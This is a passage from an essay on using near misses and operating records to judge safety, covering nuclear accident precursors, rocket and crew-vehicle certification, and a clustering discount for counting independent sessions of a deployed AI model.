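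The manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox (B&W), had the information it needed to prevent a repeat. In November 1977 one of its engineers, Kelly, asked colleagues for their thoughts on new guidelines for operators. One of them, Walters, replied that the crew had acted correctly given their training. He assumed that pressure and pressuriser level would rise and fall together, the same mistake that had misled the crew.

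In February 1978 Bert Dunn, who managed B&W's analysis of emergency cooling, wrote a much clearer warning. His *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection* (1978) explained that the water had been boiling, and that the plant had escaped damage because it was new and running at very low power. At full power, with fuel that had been in use longer, he thought it "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered. He proposed a rule for when operators could stop the pumps. The department that would have sent the rule to power companies worried that it could overfill the system and asked for a second opinion, and 13 months later it still had not sent the rule out.

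People outside B&W had also noticed the problem. According to the *Davis Besse Backgrounder*, published by the advocacy group Citizens Environment Alliance, NRC inspector James Creswell pursued the Davis-Besse event until he could raise it with two of the agency's commissioners on 22 March 1979.

Six days later, the feedwater pumps failed at Three Mile Island's second reactor in Pennsylvania, another B&W design, while it was running near full power. The relief valve stuck open and discharged water for more than two hours, according to the *Three Mile Island Incident Summary* from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE). The operators inferred from their instruments that the valve was closed and that too much water was going in, so they cut back the injection. About half the core melted. The accident killed or injured no one, but IChemE puts its cost at $973 million.

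The presidential commission that investigated the accident listed operator error as a fundamental cause and B&W's failure to heed the Davis-Besse incident as a contributing one. Derivan, in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, calls this unfair. All five licensed operators involved at Davis-Besse had agreed with turning the pumps off, and the operators at Three Mile Island made the same choice 18 months later. Derivan has an obvious interest in defending the decision, but Walters's memo supports him. The operators' agreement was weak evidence that they were right, because they had all had the same flawed training.

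### Getting warnings from one plant to another

In 1978, the year before the accident, a review committee recommended that the NRC analyse precursors systematically, using the methods of WASH-1400, a 1975 study that calculated the probability of serious accidents at US reactors. In the summer of 1979 the NRC set up a programme to do this, according to the National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

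In July 1979 the NRC also approved a new office to analyse operating data and recommend action to the rest of the agency. The NRC's *Task I.E* explains that sending the results to other plants of similar design could stop a problem from recurring there. The office's first director, Carl Michelson, had worked out before the accident that a pressuriser gauge could mislead operators. His staff relied heavily on licensee event reports, which a plant's owner must file after events such as the loss of a safety system.

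US power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. INPO screens event reports from all the plants, picks out the few with lessons for others, and sends recommendations to its members. It also sends teams to inspect plants and check whether their owners have acted on the recommendations. Its ratings affect what owners pay for insurance, which gives them a financial reason to comply. INPO keeps its plant evaluations confidential, which probably makes staff more candid but prevents outsiders from judging how well the system works.

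In 1989, after the Chernobyl disaster, nuclear operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) to exchange event reports and review each other's plants. WANO has less power over its members than INPO does, because they work under many different governments, regulators and insurers.

### How the NRC scores a near miss

A precursor ends without core damage, so analysts need another way to measure how serious it was. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* takes the failures in a real event as given and calculates the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too.

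Analysts start by screening event reports. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counts 165 reports in 2024. Analysts screened out 141 and examined the other 24, nine of which were precursors. The NRC found a tenth precursor through an inspection.

For an event that needs its own analysis, the staff use a computer model of the particular plant, which includes failure probabilities for its pumps, valves, power supplies and operators. They mark the equipment that failed as failed and leave the other probabilities unchanged. If the event disturbed the plant, for example by cutting off outside power, they calculate the probability of core damage after that disturbance. If equipment was out of order but was not needed, they calculate the increase in the probability of core damage over the time it was unavailable.

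A faulty condition counts as a precursor if it raises the estimated probability of core damage by at least one in a million. The NRC calls any event that reaches one in 10,000 important, and any that reaches one in 1,000 significant. The minimum for a disturbance can be higher than one in a million. It equals the model's estimate of the probability of core damage at that plant after a lasting loss of feedwater and of the condenser, which removes heat from the steam, with all safety equipment working. The NRC introduced this threshold to exclude routine shutdowns.

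The Waterford plant in Louisiana shows how the method works for a disturbance. On 21 March 2024 one of its main transformers failed and caught fire, and the reactor shut down automatically. The fire damaged a second transformer, which cut off outside power to half of the plant's safety equipment, and a diesel generator took over. Analysts took the shutdown and the damaged transformer as given and calculated a six-in-a-million chance that everything else needed to protect the core would fail. This was below Waterford's threshold of 18 in a million, so the event did not count as a precursor. Four months later a complete loss of outside power at South Texas Unit 1 did count, although it scored only four in a million. The number of precursors therefore doesn't quite measure how many events exceeded a fixed level of danger.

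Faulty equipment is harder to picture as a near miss, because nothing may happen while it is out of order. In April 2024 the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania had a failed diesel generator that the NRC treated as unavailable for 96 days. The agency estimated the increase in risk at between one in a million and one in 100,000.

A simplified plant with two diesels shows how such a figure is calculated. Suppose the plant loses outside power once in 30 years on average, so the chance of a loss during the 96 days that the first diesel is faulty is about 0.0088. If the second diesel fails one time in 30, and the other equipment and the operators then fail to prevent core damage one time in 100, the chance of core damage is 0.0088 × 1/30 × 1/100, or about 2.9 in a million. With the first diesel in normal condition, the chance would be one-thirtieth of that, so the fault added about 2.8 in a million.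 This assumes that the diesels fail independently, but a batch of bad fuel could stop both.

Analysts can estimate how close a near miss came to being an accident by modeling how likely the remaining safety equipment was to fail. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* uses the example of the 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama, where the core survived because enough equipment still worked. It is harder to account for failures that the model omits. Before Three Mile Island, for example, most analysts would have wrongly assumed that operators would leave the injection pumps running.

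### Fewer precursors

The NRC reports that the programme's first study, which covered 1969 to 1979, found 52 significant precursors. The study used the near misses and Three Mile Island itself to estimate a rate of 1.7 to 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years, or one in about every 220 to 590. WASH-1400 had calculated about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. An outside review in the NRC's files found the study's approach reasonable for ranking events, which takes much less precision than estimating how often cores melt.

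Significant precursors have since become very rare. The NRC identified four from 1990 to early 2012, according to *Unacceptable Risk* (2012) by the Public Interest Network, a group that wants the United States to move away from nuclear power. The last was at Davis-Besse in 2002.

Hunter reports 74 precursors of all kinds for 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten years since the programme began. Two losses of outside power account for about 65 per cent of their combined risk. Neither had a probability of core damage as high as one in 1,000, so the probabilities for all 74 events add up to less than about one in 300. The first study's estimate implies about one or two core melts over roughly 430 reactor-years. More detailed models account for some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

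The number of precursors has stopped falling. Hunter finds no significant trend over the last decade and concludes that the owners' risk management and the NRC's oversight remain effective. But with only about seven precursors a year, a trend test could easily miss a moderate deterioration. Failures of emergency diesels caused 16 precursors in the last three years of the period, matching the programme's record for a three-year period.

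US plants also run more steadily than they did around 1980, when they produced less than 60 per cent of the electricity they could have produced at full power all year. Since the early 2000s they have produced around 90 per cent. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from several per reactor per year to less than one. Davies (2026) reports in *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance* that only five of 95 reactors fell into the second of five performance categories in the NRC's ratings for 2025.

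Learning from events was only one reason for this. The NRC also ordered many changes to equipment and training after Three Mile Island, and owners earned more when their plants ran without interruption. The best evidence for learning concerns auxiliary feedwater, the backup supply a plant uses when its main feedwater fails. The NRC (1999) found that precursors involving this system became significantly rarer between 1984 and 1997. It attributed this partly to fewer unexpected demands on the system and partly to a slight fall in how often the system failed when needed.

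A test came at Davis-Besse itself in June 1985, when the plant lost all feedwater and its relief valve stuck open again. By then every US plant of this general type had an acoustic monitor that could show whether the valve had closed, according to the NRC's *Issue 125*. At Davis-Besse the monitor's light was on a wall, away from the operator's main controls. The operators closed the backup valve anyway and soon restored feedwater, and the core was unharmed.

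### Rust and seawater

In 2001, after other plants had found cracks in the nozzles that pass through the reactor vessel lid, the NRC wanted vulnerable plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor in March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, but the agency shelved it and accepted a compromise. Under the compromise, according to the anti-nuclear group NIRS (2002), FirstEnergy moved refuelling forward to 16 February and postponed maintenance on the emergency injection systems to keep them available. According to documents NIRS cites, the postponement reduced the risk from a cracked nozzle by 17 per cent.

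When workers inspected the lid, they found that acid in leaking cooling water had eaten a hole through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick was holding back the reactor's pressure. The calculation behind the 17 per cent covered cracked nozzles but not a hole in the lid. An NRC official said the agency would have shut the plant immediately if it had known about the hole, according to Ideastream's *Regulating the NRC* (2002), a public-radio report.

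Acid deposits had built up on the lid for years, and fine rust had clogged the filters of air monitors inside the building. Both were warning signs, but staff kept cleaning up and changing filters, and treated the rust as a maintenance problem. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that a wish to limit FirstEnergy's costs had strongly influenced the decision to let the plant keep running.

According to the NRC, the agency had abolished its independent operating-data office in 1999 and divided the work between two other departments. The corrosion at Davis-Besse had probably started before then, which weakens the case for blaming that decision for the missed warning. The NRC also lists Davis-Besse among nine reactors with 15 or more precursors since they started up, a record that gave reason to examine the plant more closely.

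Fukushima Daiichi had warnings too. In 1999 a storm flooded part of the Blayais plant in France and disabled some of its safety equipment. French operators improved their flood defences, but the incident did not lead to adequate protection in Japan. In 2008 engineers at TEPCO, the owner of Fukushima Daiichi, calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres, far above the height the plant could withstand. Managers asked for further study. In March 2011 a tsunami of about that height flooded the emergency diesel generators and electrical equipment, and three reactors melted down.

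Before the Fukushima accident, the useful evidence was the height of past tsunamis and the flooding at Blayais, but the organisations that had to act on it found reasons to wait. Counting diesel generator failures would not have given warning, because individual failures could have been rare until the tsunami flooded the plant.

### Core melts and the calculated rates

By the mid-2020s the world's power reactors had run for about 20,000 reactor-years and had three major core-melt accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Five reactors melted down, but Fukushima's three meltdowns had a single cause and are better counted as one accident. Counting a few smaller accidents, such as the partial melting of fuel at Saint-Laurent in France, would raise the total.

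The table shows how well three major accidents fit different average rates, assuming that accidents occur independently.

| Average rate of core-melt accidents | Expected number in 20,000 reactor-years | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 reactor-years | 2 | 32 per cent |
| 1 in 20,000 (WASH-1400) | 1 | 8 per cent |
| 1 in 100,000 (a common goal for new plants) | 0.2 | 0.1 per cent |

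The record is consistent with one accident in 10,000 reactor-years and does not rule out WASH-1400's figure. It excludes, with fair confidence, an average of one in 100,000 for the reactors that have operated worldwide, but it can't show whether a particular modern design meets that goal.

Downer doubts that operating experience can ever confirm such figures for reactors the way it did for airliners, because there are only a few hundred reactors, their designs differ, and even plants of the same type differ in their sites and modifications.

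Nuclear engineers reply that the variety among the accidents also makes them poor evidence against other plants. Chernobyl's design had dangerous flaws that Western reactors did not share, and Fukushima's sea defences were too low for its site. They add that analysts calculate core-melt rates by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and diesel generators, which have long service records, rather than by counting core melts. Precursors show whether those parts fail in the expected combinations.

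Excluding other reactors' accidents is often reasonable, but it also means excluding those reactors' safe years. US plants have run for about 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without a core melt. By the rule of three, this supports an upper bound on the core melt rate of only about one in 1,500 reactor-years. Supporting a bound of one in 100,000 would take 300,000 reactor-years without a core melt, which the 95 US reactors would need more than 3,000 years to accumulate.

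Component records are a better defence because they test many of the numbers that go into the analysis, and precursors can expose a wrong assumption about how components work together. Neither can show that the analysis includes every way a core might melt, or every cause that could disable several safeguards at once. Operating experience has therefore supplemented prior analysis in nuclear power without replacing it. The NRC uses event data to update its models and decide which plants need closer inspection, but not as the main basis for licensing a reactor.

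## Testing rockets to failure and certifying them for crew by flight history

A rocket company can lose an uncrewed rocket, study the data and launch a changed version a few weeks later, whereas a nuclear operator cannot deliberately melt reactor cores to learn how they fail. But even a frequently launched rocket does not fly enough to demonstrate the level of safety that a crew needs.

### Starship

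Starship is a rocket about 120 metres tall that the US company SpaceX is developing to carry satellites and, later, people. It consists of a booster and an upper stage that is also the spacecraft, and SpaceX intends to catch and reuse both. NASA is paying for a version that can land astronauts on the Moon. SpaceX flew full-size prototypes before analysis and component tests were complete, expected to lose many of them, and changed the design between flights.

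By mid-November 2026 SpaceX had launched Starship 15 times. The table uses the usual count of failures, which covers each flight up to re-entry and excludes landings.

| Version | Flights | Failures | Upper stage came down under control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 (April 2023 to November 2024) | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Block 2 (January to October 2025) | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Block 3 (May to November 2026) | 4 | 0 | 4 |

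A success on this count can include serious faults, as the first Block 3 flight did. Its booster could not light all its engines for the return, and its upper stage had to use fewer engines than planned, according to KIOS's *SpaceX launches its biggest, most beefed-up Starship yet on a test flight* (2026), an Associated Press report. Starship first reached orbit in September 2026. On the next flight, in November, SpaceX released 26 satellites and tested changes to the heat shield, according to Exame's *SpaceX lança Starship em missão com previsão de 14 voltas* (2026). About 22 hours after launch, the launch tower's mechanical arms caught the upper stage for the first time.

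Some flights revealed problems that SpaceX had not solved in the design. The first launch damaged the pad so badly that SpaceX added a system to flood it with water. On the same flight, the self-destruct system fired, but the rocket held together for another 40 seconds. Re-entry damaged the steering flaps on the fourth and fifth flights. Before the sixth, SpaceX removed some heat-shield tiles and chose a steeper descent, and the flaps suffered little damage.

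Other losses show that fixing one fault does not always prevent the next failure. In January 2025 a propellant leak shut down the engines of the first Block 2 ship, and SpaceX lost it. Seven weeks later it lost the second ship at a similar stage of the flight, this time after a hardware failure destroyed an engine. The third ship leaked fuel and lost control in May, and in June the ship meant for the next flight blew up on the ground. SpaceX had hoped for as many as 25 launches in 2025 but made five.

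Block 1 ended with four successes in a row, and then Block 2 failed three times running. Block 3's four successes are therefore weak evidence about Block 4, which SpaceX is now developing. They are also weak evidence about Block 3 itself, because four clean flights show only that reliability is at least 47 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If the five failures had been spread at random among the 15 flights, there would have been about a 15 per cent chance of none in the last four. SpaceX's engineers know far more from the data than anyone can infer by counting successes, but mainly about faults that have already appeared.

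Testing to failure depends on having nobody on board and on having good instruments, because investigators can rarely examine wreckage on the sea floor. Starship transmits data until it breaks up, and in May 2026 two satellites it had just released filmed it from outside. In July the ship stayed intact after toppling into the Indian Ocean, so SpaceX could photograph its tiles and engine bay. SpaceX will have to stop changing the design before people fly on Starship, because otherwise the flight record will come mostly from rockets that differ from the one they board.

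### Wreckage over the Caribbean

A rocket with no crew can still kill people on the ground, at sea or in aircraft. Cardenas and Donaldson (2025), in *SpaceX launches Starship megarocket on successful test flight*, report two upper-stage explosions over the Caribbean. Airliners had to hold, turn back or divert while the pieces fell, and after the second explosion the FAA briefly stopped departures for several Florida airports. This disruption fell on airlines and passengers who had no say in how SpaceX chose to test.

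To get a US launch licence, an operator must first show that it can launch without jeopardising uninvolved people and property, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). It therefore cannot learn about this risk by trial and error. The FAA's rules, reproduced by CustomsMobile, allow a launch only if the risks to the public meet set criteria, including a limit for most of the public of an average of one casualty in 10,000 launches. An operator can meet this limit with a rocket that often fails if it flies the rocket over empty water, keeps ships and aircraft away, and can destroy the rocket if it strays.

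So testing to failure still needs a prior demonstration of where the pieces will land. Experience cannot replace it, because fifteen flights without a casualty would not exclude a one-in-six chance of causing one on each flight. The 40-second delay on the first flight was worrying because the self-destruct system is one of the safeguards the calculation depends on.

### How NASA converts flights into a risk category

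NASA has a written rule for crediting a rocket's flight history when it buys launches for robotic spacecraft. The rule sorts rockets into three categories (NASA, 2023). Category 1, high risk, covers rockets with little or no flight history. Category 2 requires a "demonstrated reliability" of 89 per cent, and Category 3 requires 95 per cent. Cheap satellites whose loss NASA can tolerate may fly on Category 1 rockets, while the most important missions, such as the James Webb Space Telescope, need Category 3.

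NASA's certification matrix lists three ways a rocket can reach Category 3. The fewer flights it has made, the more analysis NASA requires.

| Successful flights of the same configuration | Main additional evidence |
|---|---|
| 14 in a row | No further certification requirements |
| 6, at least 3 of them in a row | A predicted reliability of 95 per cent at 80 per cent confidence, and a NASA design review |
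| 3 in a row | The same prediction, plus NASA audits, full acceptance-test results, reviews of each subsystem, independent checks of the analysis and a fault analysis of the whole vehicle |

The two shorter routes are open only to rockets from an evolved family whose maker already has a Category 3 rocket. On every route the flights must carry instruments that can verify the design, and the maker must have a process for resolving anomalies.

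NASA attaches only 50 per cent confidence to the 95 per cent figure, which makes it less demanding than it sounds. A rocket that fails one time in 20 has about an even chance of making 14 successful flights in a row, and one that fails one time in ten has a 23 per cent chance. Demonstrating 95 per cent reliability at 95 per cent confidence would take 59 successes in a row. NASA can accept the weaker standard here because the worst outcome for the mission is an expensive loss.

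A launch failure does not cancel a certification if NASA's reviewers agree with the maker about the cause and the repair. If they counted the failure in full, 14 successes and one failure would support only 89 per cent reliability at the same confidence, which is the medium-risk figure. In effect, NASA removes the failure from the record if the diagnosis is convincing, which gives the rocket more credit than it would get under most models of reliability growth.

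### Falcon 9 after two losses

SpaceX's Falcon 9, a smaller rocket than Starship, flew for years before it carried astronauts. Digital Trends reports that SpaceX had made 18 successful launches in a row when a Falcon 9 carrying a cargo capsule broke up 139 seconds after lift-off in June 2015. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said that success had probably made the company complacent.

A strut holding a helium bottle inside the upper stage's oxygen tank had snapped. SpaceX blamed a faulty part, but *NASA Investigation Linked 2015 Falcon 9 Failure to Design Error* reports that NASA's review team thought a design error was the likely cause. SpaceX had used an industrial-grade part in a place where its failure would destroy the rocket. According to the review, as quoted by Space Explored (2021), SpaceX had not adequately tested the part under flight loads and had disregarded the manufacturer's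 advice to allow a fourfold safety margin. A company can screen out faulty parts, but if the cause is a design error, its engineers may have made the same kind of mistake elsewhere.

In September 2016 another Falcon 9 exploded on the launch pad during fuelling for an engine test, destroying a $200 million satellite. According to Spaceflight Now's *New helium tank for SpaceX crew launches still waiting to fly*, engineers thought that oxygen had frozen in a gap between a helium bottle's aluminium liner and its carbon wrapping, and that friction or breaking fibres had ignited it. They could not identify a single root cause. SpaceX changed how it loaded fuel and helium, and by May 2018 it had launched successfully 28 times in a row.

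Before astronauts flew, NASA required a redesigned helium bottle as well as a change of procedure, and then seven successful flights of the rocket in a "frozen" crew configuration. The first flight of Block 5, the version of Falcon 9 intended for crew, did not count because it still had the old bottles. The 28 successful flights could not show how the new bottles would behave, although on numbers alone they were the stronger evidence. They support a reliability of 90 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, while seven successes support only about 65 per cent.

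Seven flights were still few. A rocket that fails one time in ten would complete seven flights in a row without failure 48 per cent of the time. SpaceX's contract required that the chance of a mission killing or permanently disabling a crew member be no more than 1 in 270. By the rule of three, it would take about 810 missions without such a loss to support that figure from flights alone.

### What filled the gap

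NASA filled most of the gap with calculation. GAO's *NASA Commercial Crew Program* (2018) describes how analysts model the sequences of events that could kill a crew and add up their probabilities. Debris in orbit contributed the most to the total, so rocket launches alone could never have demonstrated the 1-in-270 figure, which covers a whole mission of up to 210 days. Aviation Week's *NASA Aiming for Safer Space Taxis With Analytical Risk Assessment* gives the requirement for launch and re-entry alone as 1 in 500.

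These numbers depended heavily on who calculated them. GAO found that NASA's programme office planned to assess the spacecraft against 1 in 270, the programme's chief safety officer against 1 in 200, and the agency's final review against 1 in 150. They also disagreed about which debris model to use and whether to count inspections in orbit, so the same spacecraft could pass one assessment and fail another. The programme manager thought the figure was best used for design, and SpaceX and Boeing, the other company building a crew capsule, did use it that way when they added shielding against debris.

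Engineers also tested particular hazards directly. Turbines in Falcon 9's engines had cracked in development tests, and NASA told SpaceX that this was unacceptable for crewed flight. SpaceX redesigned the part and had to complete qualification tests without any cracks. NASA spent about $34 million on more tests of SpaceX's parachutes. Because SpaceX wanted to fuel the rocket with astronauts on board, it agreed to demonstrate the procedure five times in the final crew configuration before any crew flew. A NASA engineering study of this procedure found a few causes of danger that nobody had recognised.

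Engineers can learn more from each such test than from an ordinary flight, because they choose the conditions most likely to expose a fault. But they have to think of a hazard before they can test for it.

An escape system was the crew's main protection during launch against hazards that everyone had missed. The Crew Dragon capsule has engines that can push it away from an exploding rocket. If one launch in 50 fails, and the crew escapes nine times out of ten, one launch in 500 kills the crew. A modest claim about the rocket's reliability can therefore support a much stronger claim about the crew's safety. The 2015 accident gave some reason to believe that a capsule could survive a rocket failure, because the cargo capsule would have survived if its software had not prevented it, according to Scientific American's *SpaceX Rocket Explosion Likely Caused by Faulty Strut, Musk Says*.

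The escape system needs evidence too. Seven flights support a rocket reliability of only 65 per cent, so the escape system would have to work more than 99 per cent of the time to meet the 1-in-500 target. SpaceX tested a complete escape twice, once from the ground and once in flight. In April 2019 a capsule exploded on a test stand as engineers prepared to fire its escape engines. Nobody was inside, but the fault could have killed a crew if it had first appeared with astronauts on board. SpaceX replaced the valves responsible.

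NASA certified Falcon 9 and Crew Dragon in 2020, and by June 2026 they had completed 12 crewed missions for the programme. Those missions alone rule out only a loss rate above about 22 per cent. Falcon 9 has a much longer record because it also launches satellites, and each of those flights tests most of the same hardware without a crew.

### The Space Shuttle

NASA never flew the Space Shuttle into space without a crew. Two astronauts flew the first mission in April 1981. They had ejection seats, but from the fifth mission onwards crews had no way to escape from an exploding rocket. The Shuttle flew 135 missions before it was retired in 2011. *Challenger* broke up during the 25th, in January 1986, and *Columbia* during the 113th, in February 2003. Each accident killed seven people.

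The 24 successes before *Challenger* could not have shown that the Shuttle was safe. At 95 per cent confidence, they were consistent with a loss rate of nearly one flight in eight. At the programme's eventual rate of one loss in about 67 flights, NASA would have had a 70 per cent chance of completing 24 flights without a loss.

The flights did produce warnings. Engineers who examined the Shuttle's solid-fuel boosters after recovering them from the sea found that hot gas had eroded rubber seals in the joints, which the design did not allow for. But the boosters had worked, and managers came to treat the damage as acceptable, even arguing that seals eroded by a third of their thickness still had a safety factor of three. *Challenger* then launched in colder weather than any earlier Shuttle, and its seals failed. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident,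 objected that damage nobody had intended or understood could not be a measure of safety.

The same thing happened with insulating foam. It repeatedly broke off the fuel tank and chipped the orbiter's heat-resistant tiles, although the design rules prohibited anything from hitting them. Because the orbiters kept coming home, NASA gradually came to see the foam as a maintenance problem. On *Columbia*'s last launch, a large piece punched a hole in the leading edge of the wing, and hot gas destroyed the orbiter during reentry.

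A simple example shows why a safe return was poor evidence that the Shuttle could tolerate seal damage. If seals were damaged on every second flight, and the damage had a 1 in 30 chance of destroying the Shuttle each time, NASA would still have a 67 per cent chance of completing 24 flights, 12 of them with damaged seals. Managers could take those 12 flights as demonstrations that the design tolerates damage, even though an engineer could see them as precursors to an accident, with no known reason why the next damaged seal should not destroy the Shuttle. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called the managers' gradual acceptance of such damage the normalisation of deviance.

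If the same boosters had been flying without a crew, NASA could have kept launching them until a seal failed, and then redesigned the joint. With people on board, it needed to act on the partial failures. GAO reports that the board investigating the *Columbia* accident found that people had trouble getting dissenting opinions to the top, and that some officials both ran the programme and oversaw its safety. The board recommended an independent technical authority. In 2018 GAO found that the commercial crew programme had again given one person both jobs, so the same official would endorse certification twice.

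### Starliner's crewed test

Boeing's Starliner capsule flew to orbit twice without a crew before NASA put astronauts on it. According to GAO, NASA documented in August 2019 that Boeing met its loss-of-crew requirement. Four months later, the first flight failed to reach the International Space Station because the capsule's clock was wrong. The second flight reached the station in 2022, but some of the capsule's thrusters failed.

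Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams took off in Starliner on 5 June 2024 for a mission of eight to 14 days. As they approached the station, thrusters failed and the capsule could no longer manoeuvre fully. The crew regained control and docked. NASA kept the capsule at the station for most of the summer while engineers ran tests on the ground, then brought it back without a crew in September. The astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

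In February 2026 NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, although nobody had been hurt. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that engineers had never fully understood the thruster risks from the earlier flights and that the repairs were incomplete (Astronomy, *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*). According to NASASpaceflight (2026), investigators also found that Boeing's propulsion system could operate outside the limits engineers had qualified it for.

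NASA had also given credit for older experience. In June 2026 its inspector general concluded that the agency had been overconfident because Boeing had a long history in spaceflight and was using parts that had flown before (summarised in NASA OIG's *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*). Those parts had flown on other spacecraft, so their record could not show how they would work together in Starliner.

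NASA says its wish to have two companies able to carry crews distorted its judgement of Starliner's risks. But having two companies also helped make the failure survivable, because Wilmore and Williams could reach the station, wait there for months and return in the other company's spacecraft. Starliner's next flight will carry only cargo, and NASA does not expect to certify it for crew before 2027.

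### Artemis

Artemis, NASA's programme to return astronauts to the Moon, has an even shorter record. Its rocket, the Space Launch System, had flown only once, without a crew, before it launched four astronauts on a trip around the Moon in April 2026. One success shows with 95 per cent confidence only that a rocket's reliability is at least 5 per cent, so NASA had to rely almost entirely on analysis, ground tests and an escape system.

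The heat shield on the uncrewed 2022 flight had also come back damaged, having shed charred material in a way engineers had not predicted. NASA kept the same basic design for the crewed flight and changed the return path to limit the damage. This resembles the Shuttle decisions, with the important difference that NASA had an explanation as well as a capsule that had survived. It had reproduced the damage in ground tests and traced it to gas trapped in the material. Some former NASA engineers still thought the explanation too uncertain to risk a crew on. The safe return in April is evidence in NASA's favour, but one flight is not enough to settle the disagreement.

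NASA has since added a step before the first landing. Artemis III, which it had planned as a landing, will now stay in Earth orbit in 2027, where astronauts will practise docking with Starship, Blue Origin's Blue Moon lander, or both. KIOS reports that Artemis IV could land two people as soon as 2028, using whichever lander is safer and ready first.

If NASA chooses Starship, each Moon landing will need several tanker flights to refuel the lander in orbit, with estimates ranging from six to 22. These flights will carry no crew, so SpaceX can accept failures, and each flight will add to the rocket's launch record. The tanker flights will not test the landing or the ascent from the Moon, for which NASA plans one uncrewed demonstration. The crew will have the least protection during the ascent, because no escape system can carry them back to Earth if the lander's engines fail to start.

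## Counting independent exposures of a deployed AI model

AI models build up operating experience faster than any aircraft or rocket. People query language models billions of times a day (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, 2026). Suppose a developer reports a billion sessions with one model, none of which ended in a particular kind of serious harm. If these sessions were independent exposures, the rule of three would put the failure rate below three in a billion. The number of independent exposures is usually much lower, because many sessions resemble each other and most could not have led to the harm.

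### Choosing the unit

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A harmless token is hardly an exposure, because each token depends on the ones before it and a harmful act such as breaking into a computer takes many tokens. Yet a developer who counted tokens would have a record hundreds of times longer than one who counted sessions.

For a chat assistant, the session is usually a reasonable unit to count. Each session starts from the same weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine the model's behaviour) and normally contains nothing from other users' conversations. When a model works as an agent, using tools such as a browser or a command line, the whole task is a better unit. A task can involve hundreds of tool calls, and a file that the model changes early can affect everything it does later.

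Sometimes the unit counted should be the customer. A company that builds a product on the model gives every session the same system prompt (a set of standing instructions) and usually the same tools. If a badly worded instruction leads the model to delete files, the model may do so in many of that company's sessions but not in other customers' sessions.

All copies of a model have identical weights, so they share the same flaws. Developers usually let the model pick at random among likely tokens, so the same request can get different answers, and an assessor learns more from repeating it than from rerunning a deterministic program. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, always chose the likeliest token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests. With random choice and 10,000 attempts at each request, it gave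 at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them. But an assessor can learn from those attempts only how the model handles those 313 requests.

An assessor could count each session as a separate test of the model, even though the weights are identical, if past and future sessions were drawn at random from the same population. Tosses of a single coin are separate tests of that coin in the same way. In practice, sessions come in groups that share instructions, tools and users, so the assessor can't assume that each one is a separate test.

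### The clustering discount

People in one household tend to give similar answers, so survey statisticians have a formula for grouped data. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) apply this formula to repeated answers from one language model.

Let each group contain *m* sessions, let *v* be the variance of one session's outcome, and let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of two sessions in the same group. If the sessions were independent, the variance of the number of failures in a group would be *mv*. Correlation adds ρ*v* for each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs of sessions, which brings the variance to *mv*[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]. A record of *n* sessions therefore estimates the failure rate only as precisely as this many independent ones:

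effective *n* = *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Suppose a billion sessions fall into groups of 1,000, with a correlation ρ of 0.1 between failures in the same group. Dividing the billion by 1 + 999 × 0.1, or 100.9, gives the equivalent of about 10 million independent sessions. When failures are rare, ρ is roughly the chance that a second session in a group fails if the first one did, which here is one in ten.

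| Correlation within groups of 1,000 | Effective number of sessions | Upper bound on failures per billion sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 billion | 3 |
| 0.01 | 91 million | 33 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 million | 300 |
| 0.5 | 2 million | 1,500 |
| 1 | 1 million | 3,000 |

A group of sessions with correlation ρ never counts for more than 1/ρ independent sessions, however large the group grows. If the correlation is 0.1, the limit is ten. More use by the same customers therefore adds almost nothing to the evidence, while doubling the number of customers doubles it.

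Bay and Yearick warn that the formula is exact for estimating an average rate but not for the chance of seeing at least one event, which is what matters for a clean record. Here the formula is slightly cautious. In the least favourable case with a correlation of 0.1, a few bad groups fail in one session in ten and the rest never fail. A bad group of 1,000 sessions would almost certainly show at least one failure, so a million clean groups rule out more than about three bad groups in a million. That limits failures to about three in ten million sessions, as the formula implies. Under other patterns with the same correlation, failures are less likely to go unseen.

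A harder problem is that nobody can measure ρ for a failure that has never happened. An assessor can measure it for more common kinds of misbehaviour, but then has to argue that the rare kind would be no more clustered than those.

Sessions in different groups can also be correlated because they share a date. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tracked misbehaviour in ChatGPT across several OpenAI GPT-5 models. For the typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next. OpenAI was also updating system prompts in those months, so the cause is uncertain. If an update can change behaviour everywhere at once, the whole deployment is one large group. Even a correlation of one in a million across all sessions would reduce the billion sessions to the equivalent of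 about a million independent ones.

### The relevance discount

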